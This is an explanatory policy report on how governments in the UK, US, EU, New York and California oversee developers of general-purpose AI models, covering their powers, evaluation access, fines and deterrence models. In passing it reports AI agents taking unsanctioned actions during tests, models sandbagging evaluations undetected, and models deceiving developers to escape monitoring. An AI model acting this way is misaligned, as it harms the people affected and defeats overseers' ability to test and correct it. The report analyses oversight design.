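# Designing government units that support and audit developers of general-purpose AI

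## What these government units do and where they exist

Several governments have set up units to oversee the companies that build general-purpose AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States created theirs in November 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. The newest unit is in New York State, which finished the law behind it in March 2026 and starts to enforce that law in January 2027. Officials in these units write guidance for developers, test models and, in some places, punish breaches of the law. Governments are still working out whom to hire, what powers to give the units and how to change what they ask of developers.

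A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Claude, GPT and Gemini are well-known families of such models. The term entered law with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Act imposes extra duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model is presumed to carry that risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

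A regulator of hiring software can look at one product in one use. The same approach would miss much of what a general-purpose model can do, because the developer shapes the model's abilities and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, and if it can, the images may appear in any country where people can use the model.

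### Why developers are hard to oversee

Developers know far more about their models than the state does. Their staff see safety problems first and also decide whether to report them. Schwab and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, a term from earlier research on incident reporting. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that offers developers one accepted way to meet their duties, leaves much of this asymmetry in place for near misses. Its near-miss procedure applies only if the developer itself has reasonable grounds to think that its safety case for the model has materially weakened.

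Elsewhere, governments often require a risk assessment but don't require anyone to submit it to them. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions that the study found require anyone to send the result to a named authority. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because in 46 percent of the provisions a public authority does the assessment and so already has the result.

Models also gain abilities after the main training run. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its V3 model in December 2024, after 2.788 million hours of chip time on the main run. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which owed its strong reasoning to post-training, a further round of training after the main run. An official who had tested V3 in December would have learned little about how well R1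 reasoned. Connecting a model to other software can also add abilities, because the model can then carry out several steps and change an outside system before any person looks at the result.

R1 came only weeks after V3, while AI laws can take a year or more to apply. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York first signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and it takes effect a little over a year later. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply twelve months later. V3 and R1 are only one pair of Chinese models, so they illustrate the pace of development but don't establish the average. Prabhakar and colleagues also report that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind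 the strongest American ones. If that gap holds, a unit that finds a dangerous ability in one developer's model can expect to find it in other developers' models within a year.

### Guiding, assessing and enforcing

A government unit can guide developers of general-purpose AI, assess their models and enforce the law against them. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists all three tasks for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these developers.

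Guidance turns a broad legal duty into something an engineer can act on. The AI Office's main piece of guidance is the Code of Practice, which the Office worked on with developers, scientists and other outside experts.

Assessment covers two easily confused jobs, evaluation and audit. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it produces new evidence. An audit is an outsider's check on whether a developer's claims are true and its duties met, so it requires an existing claim or duty to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) carries out evaluations. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents (models that act through software tools) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

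New York will enforce its disclosure rule with fines from January 2027. A large developer that operates a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file will face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of state law published by the New York State Senate. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is little money for a company of this kind, though other penalties under the Act can be added.

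The three tasks can be split between bodies, as they are in New York. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers developers, receives their reports of critical safety incidents and recommends changes to the law (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT can also impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement. A separate team under the state's attorney general will lead enforcement of the Act as a whole (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The split separates the officials who talk to developers every week from the lawyers who may sue them, but it also makes the lawyers depend on DIGIT for much of their information.

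### Testing by agreement and oversight by law

The British and American units test models by agreement with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the technology secretary established it on 2 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

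Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2025) presented it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

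Ministers changed the name and emphasis of both bodies in 2025. In February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" in the institute's name would become "Security", and the institute was to gain a team to research criminal misuse, as Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The American change came in June with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A unit that rests on a minister's decision can be set up and redirected quickly. The AI Act, by contrast, sets out the AI Office's tasks. No single commissioner can change the Act, though the EU's legislators can, and they amended it in 2026.

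The AI Office and New York's DIGIT have legal powers over developers. The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose sanctions. It is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe, and only two of its six internal units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", have names that suggest oversight. DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and it may make its own rules (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Hochul signed the final version of DIGIT's founding law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Six months later she announced DIGIT's first full-time hire (Spangler). By mid-November DIGIT had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE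 Act*, 2026).

| Unit | Parent body | Origin | Footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; present name since February 2025 | Agreement with developers |
| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, US Department of Commerce | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute; present name since June 2025 | Agreement with developers |
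| AI Office | European Commission | January 2024 | Legal powers under the AI Act |
| DIGIT | New York Department of Financial Services | Final law March 2026; first full-time hire September 2026 | Legal powers under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit | New York Attorney General's Office | November 2026 | Leads enforcement of the RAISE Act |

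### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Units with legal powers over developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues looked for them in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government guidance. They did not accept summaries or news reports as sources.

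For each jurisdiction, the researchers looked for texts on four matters: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibitions and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Claude models helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 101 legal and policy documents containing 382 relevant provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22 percent) are binding law.

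Those documents name 144 governance bodies. Governments created 31 of them for AI; the rest are mostly ministries, sector regulators and data protection authorities that took on AI later or deal with it only marginally. The researchers classed nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but the label overstates the role of five of them, AISI and the institutes of Canada, Germany, India and Australia, which have no enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have such powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill before parliament.

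Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, counting the AI Office, have a safety institute or similar body that tests models. The researchers found no text in any of the eleven that gives this body a duty to monitor breaches of prohibitions. Of the 127 prohibitions they counted across all jurisdictions, 56 percent name nobody who would notice a breach. Where a text names an independent monitor, it is a court, a police force, a purchasing ministry or some other body that existed for another purpose.

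The lack of a link to the testing bodies matters more for some prohibitions than for others. Ninety of the 127 forbid a use of AI, such as scraping facial images. A laboratory that tests models is badly placed to see how customers use them, and the police or a data protection authority may be better placed to do so. Another 24 forbid a system from having a certain capability at all. Testing is the obvious way to detect a breach of these, so the missing link is much harder to defend. The finding is less serious for the AI Office, which has its powers over developers whether or not it also polices prohibitions.

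The testing bodies also have little binding law to support their work. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework law. Ninety of the 136 allow or require the party under examination to test itself. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU the main gap is authority, not capability. Their data support the claim about authority but cannot show that the bodies are capable, because the study recorded the powers each body holds on paper and not its staff, budget or technical skill.

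The study has other limits that matter just as much to anyone designing a unit. It leaves out defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, so its counts exclude CAISI and the New York offices. Its twenty jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, and the study warns against generalising from them. Its categories are based partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. It would also miss any active body that no document names.

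A unit's legal powers do not always show how much influence it has. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it creates no enforceable duty. A unit without powers may therefore have more influence than its founding documents suggest. Some units may also have powers they do not use.

Designers of such a unit must decide whom it should employ, which powers it needs, and how it should revise its requirements as models change. Legal texts specify what officials may do, but not how well they do it. Formal models of inspection and fines, and arguments about institutional form, can show which arrangements should work under given assumptions. Field experiments on inspectors and auditors test some of those assumptions, mostly in other industries. The rest of the evidence comes from the long record of regulators of banks, medicines, aircraft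 and nuclear plants, from observation of the AI units at work, and from their first cases.

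## Powers written into law in the European Union, New York and California

The three laws differ widely in which powers officials hold, what must happen before they use them, and what a developer risks by refusing to comply. EU officials may examine a model's internals and order it off the market, while New York and California rely on developers' own reports and on fines that a large company could easily pay.

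In the EU, only the European Commission may enforce the duties of developers of general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities can ask the Commission to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, where splitting enforcement between 27 national authorities has slowed it. The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026).

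### From a request for documents to a fine

Officials would normally begin by asking for documents, under the terms in *Article 91*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission may demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list what the developer has to supply, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The article sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

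If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on either of two grounds, after the office consults the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. The office may check whether a developer is complying, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, without first requesting documents. Christoph describes the EU powers as a sequence designed to escalate, and officials will probably use them that way, but the Act requires this only in part. In an urgent case about systemic risk, the office could start with an evaluation.

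The European Commission's next step is to "request" a measure under *Article 93*. The request works as an order, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can ask the developer to take steps to comply with the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, to take steps to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is the harshest measure in the article, but the only stated condition, a low one, is that it be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would have to defend the withdrawal as proportionate before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and would presumably want an evaluation first.

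The article's compliance measures refer to Articles 53 and 54, which apply to developers of general-purpose models generally, but oddly omit Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer's risk assessment is poor, the Commission therefore cannot order a better one as a compliance measure. It has to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, or fine the developer for breaching Article 55.

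Before a request for information, an evaluation or a measure, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. The dialogue matters most before a measure, when the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. The Commission gets a remedy without years of litigation, but nobody establishes whether there was a breach, so other developers have less guidance about what counts as one.

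As a final step, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it falsely, ignores a measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine in all these cases at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

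Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The lower figures match those in Article 99, which covers false information in cases about other kinds of AI, and may come from there. Under Article 101, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion whether it breaches its safety duties or refuses to give officials access. If the maximum for refusal were €500 million, as in Christoph's account, the developer could risk a smaller fine by refusing access than by letting officials find a breach. Actual fines may fall well below the ceiling, since the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take account of commitments, including those in the Code of Practice.

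### Access to weights, code and staff tools

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which outside software uses to send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rest. An implementing regulation adds detail to an existing law, and the Commission can adopt one without a new vote in the European Parliament. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

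Officials who want access must issue a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. They may ask for the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running. Access may include, "but is not limited to", every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot nominally comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

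In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the draft's breadth on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. His main example is METR, an outside evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. This is good evidence that ordinary API access can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that evaluators need access to the weights. On Uuk's account, METR's problem was that it could not see the model's internal reasoning, which a developer can share without handing over the weights.

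Uuk also asked for access to versions of the model without its safety training and filters, because testing only the finished product can fail to show what the model would do if somebody removed its safeguards. The final regulation does not mention these versions, but the clause on employees' access may cover them if some of the developer's staff can use them.

CCIA Europe, a computer industry trade association, objected to almost all of this. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". The association wanted API access to be the normal method and anything deeper to be a last resort, and it warned that the reference to employees' access would set a dangerous precedent. The Commission kept the whole list and made clear that it is open-ended. The final text does not put API access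 first, but it does require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a requirement that developers could argue over in court.

A sharper dispute concerned logs, the records that software companies routinely keep of who uses their systems and what they do. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the work. Uuk supported the rule because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model to pass them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security tool and that the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against cyberattack. It proposed controlled test environments that keep the logs running.

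Both sides have a point. The security problem grows with the depth of access, because an evaluator with access to weights is a tempting target for thieves, and a theft would be harder to detect or reconstruct without logs. The March draft, as quoted by PPC Land, would have let the Commission make developers "disable and remove" logging. The final text keeps only "disable". Since the power is optional, the AI Office could accept a controlled environment in one case and insist on switching off the logs in another.

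### Who may carry out an evaluation

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel, the group of outside experts who advise the AI Office. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with AI companies, has been appointed as an evaluator before, or has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months.

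These are factors to consider and do not automatically exclude anyone. An expert who left a developer ten months ago could in principle be appointed. Uuk compared the draft with the rules of older EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests over five years. He accepted that AI has too few qualified evaluators for rules that strict. He proposed allowing people to come straight from developers until August 2028 and tightening the rule afterwards, with a twelve-month bar on taking a job at a developer after the appointment ends.

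The Commission adopted only part of this. Experts must now declare their interests, which the draft had not required. The regulation sets no period after which stricter rules apply and does not bar experts from moving to a developer afterwards, so an evaluator who hopes for a job in the industry can take one as soon as the appointment ends.

The final text also lets developers send "reasoned observations" about an expert, after CCIA Europe complained that developers could not object to one with ties to a competitor. The Commission may end an appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This standard of proof is demanding, presumably to stop developers from delaying evaluations by challenging one expert after another. CCIA Europe also objected that members of the Scientific Panel could raise the alarm about a model and then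 receive the contract to evaluate it, but the Commission still allows this.

### Stopping a model before the case begins

The most contested clause lets the Commission take interim measures against a developer, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

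CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had given itself a power that the AI Act does not contain. An implementing regulation cannot go further than the law it implements, and the Act provides only for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" in cases that may end in a fine. A power to block a model is hard to describe as a safeguard for the developer. But Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate, so an interim measure may add less than it seems to. The Commission left the clause in. Only the Court of Justice could settle whether it is lawful, and a developer is unlikely to seek a ruling until the Commission blocks a model.

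The association also wanted developers to have a hearing before any interim measure, a right they may already have. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, including the right to be heard before a decision. But that law makes an exception for urgent cases, and interim measures require urgency. Uuk, by contrast, wanted the Commission to be able to impose interim measures after proceedings open too, because investigating a complex model may take a long time and new dangers can emerge meanwhile. The final text still allows them only before proceedings open.

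### The developer's defence

Once the Commission has reached preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft had allowed 14, and the Commission extended this after CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. A developer can request an extension before the deadline passes. Its reply may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, about the length of a short book, and supporting evidence goes in annexes that don't count towards the limit. CCIA Europe also asked for a waiver of the page limit and did not get it, but the limit seems unlikely to be a serious handicap.

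The developer can see the Commission's file only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings. It then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. The developer can also give the Commission the names of a small group of lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally read the entire file without redactions. They may not be employees of the developer, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with it or a competitor within three years of the investigation. This lets the developer's side test the evidence without giving its staff the secrets of rivals or customers.

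A case may start with a complaint from those customers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a form that the Commission opened on 31 July 2026 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If their complaint led to proceedings, they can comment before the Commission closes the case. Uuk warned that a developer could punish a complainant with worse access or higher prices, and asked for a rule that keeps complainants' names confidential by default. The final regulation has no such rule, though a company can ask the Commission to treat particular information as confidential.

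The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A request for documents, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a commitment, if the decision rested on false information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The final text introduces these reasons with "including", so the Commission can also reopen a case for others. The draft had allowed reopening "at any time", but the final text drops those words. CCIA Europe had wanted reopening only for significant new evidence.

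In the regulation as a whole, the industry won more time and a limited right to challenge experts, but it did not get what it wanted on the rules that determine how deeply the AI Office can examine a model.

### How the Scientific Panel raises an alert

The EU has given outside experts a formal way to prompt the use of these powers. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel has sixty members, and one of their tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which would bring the extra duties. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer.

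*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel must vote for the alert, which means 31 people if every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order a measure. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the panel supplies it. If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the European Commission on what to do.

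The AI Office must decide quickly how to respond to an alert, but it can also close the alert and do nothing. The rules on alerts don't require it to give reasons, although it must do so when it refuses a panel request to obtain documents from a developer. An alert may influence the office mainly because ignoring 31 experts would be awkward, especially if the model later caused harm and the alert became public.

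The panel may find it harder to get the evidence for an alert than to get the votes. It has no power of its own over developers. To obtain documents, the member leading the work needs the support of a third of the panel, twenty people at full strength, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the assigned contributors may read the documents, so the rest of the panel would have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence. This rule protects trade secrets, but it makes the alert most useful for risks that experts can demonstrate from public information or their own tests.

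### Stronger powers over products than over models

In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office a second set of powers, in some respects tougher than the first. They cover AI systems, the Act's term for finished products such as chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole overseer of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can recover the full cost of a case from a company that has broken the rules, and they must publish their decisions.

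Articles 88 to 94 give the AI Office no power to inspect the premises of a model's developer and impose no duty to publish what an evaluation found. The rules for models are also weaker on daily penalties, which put pressure on a company for as long as it refuses to cooperate. In cases about systems, these penalties can reach 5 percent of average daily income or turnover, about €6.8 million a day for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. Article 101 mentions such payments for developers of models but, as Uuk pointed out, sets no grounds, procedure or maximum. The final version of the implementing regulation did not solve this problem. The July amendment also makes a broken commitment a ground for a fine in cases about systems. Article 101 has no equivalent, so the Commission would have to argue that a developer which breaks a commitment has ignored a measure or breached the Act in some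 other way.

This difference is hard to justify in principle, since a chatbot's most dangerous abilities usually come from the model. More likely, lawmakers borrowed the rules for systems from existing product safety law and left the model chapter as it was. The gap may also be narrower in practice. Information from a case about a system can be used for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include the duties for models, so an inspection concerning a chatbot could supply evidence against the model's developer. However, inspections can cover only premises within the EU, and most leading developers do their research elsewhere.

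### New York's office and its fines

The main duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, if the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Governor Hochul had complained that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. Both states require the same transparency reports and safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and both define catastrophic risk identically (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

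New York went further mainly by creating DIGIT, which answers to the state's superintendent of financial services. DIGIT may charge large developers fees and must issue an annual report, which Government Technology also lists among its tasks. Its power to make rules matters most in a fast-changing field, because the office can adjust the details of what developers report without waiting for the legislature. It cannot use rules to give itself powers the Act does not support, such as a right to withdraw a model.

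Fees make an office less dependent on the state budget, but they fall on only the handful of companies that have both a frontier model and revenue above $500 million. If two of them merged or one left the state, the rest would have to pay more or the office would have to work with a smaller budget.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to IRMI's summary, such incidents include a loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Each of these conditions leaves room for judgment, and the developer is the first to judge whether they are met. According to the governor's announcement, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), the 72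 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates for two weeks before reaching that conclusion could still report on time.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or makes false statements. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal called the stakes "modest", and $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a company just above the revenue threshold. The publicity and the documents disclosed in court would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

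### California's use of existing bodies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, relies on an existing office instead of creating a new one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, compared with three days in New York. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which is sooner than New York requires.

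Normally every three months, large developers also send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

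A large developer can incur that penalty for failing to publish its framework, failing to report an incident, making false statements about risk, or departing from its own framework. Because each developer writes its own framework, the last ground perversely puts a company that promises a lot at more risk of a penalty than one that promises little. Public criticism of weak frameworks may counteract this, but no Californian official can order a developer to write a stronger one.

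| | European Union | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Recipient of incident reports | AI Office | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for reports | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general; DIGIT for missing disclosure statements | Attorney general |
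| Government evaluation of a model | Yes, with weights and source code if appropriate | No | No |
| Withdrawal of a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Fees on developers | None for oversight of models | Yes | None |

The maximum penalties differ widely. A company with a turnover of 50 billion, in dollars or euros, could be fined up to 1.5 billion in the EU, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. But New York and California require little that a competent developer would find hard to do, and a small fine may be enough to make a company file a report. The AI Office may have to persuade a developer to give access to its weights or withdraw a profitable product, and a small fine would not be enough to do that.

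The EU's AI Act leaves the AI Office almost complete freedom over whether to use these powers. Articles 91 to 93 say what the Commission "may" do, and an office that never sent a request or evaluated a model would not breach them. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. A developer may well cooperate in such a dialogue because a formal demand could follow, but it may also calculate that the demand will never come. The Act's wording is the same either way, so only the conduct of officials and developers can show which is the case.

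Staffing has the same problem. Since July 2026 the Act has included a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who write the EU's budget still decide how many engineers the office can have.

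## Formal models of inspections and fines

The power to fine a developer deters a breach only if the developer expects officials to find it. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, combined the two in what became the standard economic model of deterrence. He assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits as other people do. An offender gains from the breach either way and pays the fine only if officials catch it. A company that cares only about its average profit will therefore comply when

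chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

A developer with a turnover of €40 billion might gain €100 million by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it could then release a model a few weeks earlier. A fine at the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would be €1.2 billion, so the developer complies if it puts the chance of detection above 8.3 percent (€100 million divided by €1.2 billion). If the fine were $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, the developer would net about €99 million even if detection were certain.

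The 8.3 percent depends on the value of an early release and the fine the developer expects, and officials can only guess at both. If an early release were worth €1.2 billion, the fine would not be a sufficient deterrent even if detection were certain. If the developer expected a fine of only a tenth of the ceiling, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83 percent.

Becker noticed that a state can halve the chance of detection, double the fine and leave the average penalty unchanged. Since inspectors cost money and fines cost almost nothing to impose, rare inspections with heavy fines seem cheaper. Whether they deter equally well depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A company that dislikes risk will be deterred more by the larger fine, while one that likes risk will be deterred more by a higher chance of detection. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States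 in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the punishment. Those studies covered crimes such as robbery and burglary, so we can infer little from them about the boards of large technology companies.

### How skill can replace frequency

Inspectors can examine a model and miss a breach. The chance of detection is therefore the share of releases they inspect multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds an existing breach. If inspectors find only one breach in five, they need to inspect about 42 percent of releases to make the developer in the example comply, compared with 8.3 percent if they never missed a breach. If they find half of breaches, about 17 percent is enough. If they find fewer than one in twelve, even inspecting every release would not deter this developer.

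In theory, repeated inspections make faults more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 controls on its use of personal data. An auditor checks eight of them and recognises a faulty one 80 percent of the time, so the chance of catching any given fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 69 percent. In this formula, doubling the number of controls checked has the same effect as doubling the detection rate, so it doesn't quite support the book's conclusion that better detection or better targeting matters more than more auditors. That conclusion rests on cost, since automated checks can raise the detection rate cheaply.

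The 69 percent figure also holds only if the result of each audit is independent of the others. An auditor who missed a fault through bad luck may find it next year, but one who lacks the right test will miss it every year. The second case is more worrying for general-purpose AI, because a model may underperform on purpose and the testers may have no way to detect it.

A small unit also has to divide its staff among developers. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes earlier work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on one inspector and two firms. If each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should spread the effort over both firms. If each extra hour adds more, the inspector should pick one firm at random and examine it thoroughly. A deep evaluation of a model probably fits the second case, because testers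 may need weeks to set up their access before they find anything. That would favour a few thorough evaluations, in an order developers can't predict.

### When inspectors respond to developers

Becker's model treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors also make choices. Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) that ignoring this leads to false conclusions about fines. In his inspection game, a firm prefers to break the rule if nobody will inspect and to comply if somebody will. The inspector prefers to inspect if the firm is breaking the rule and to save the effort if it isn't. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If firms always comply, inspectors stop inspecting, so firms start to cheat and inspectors return.

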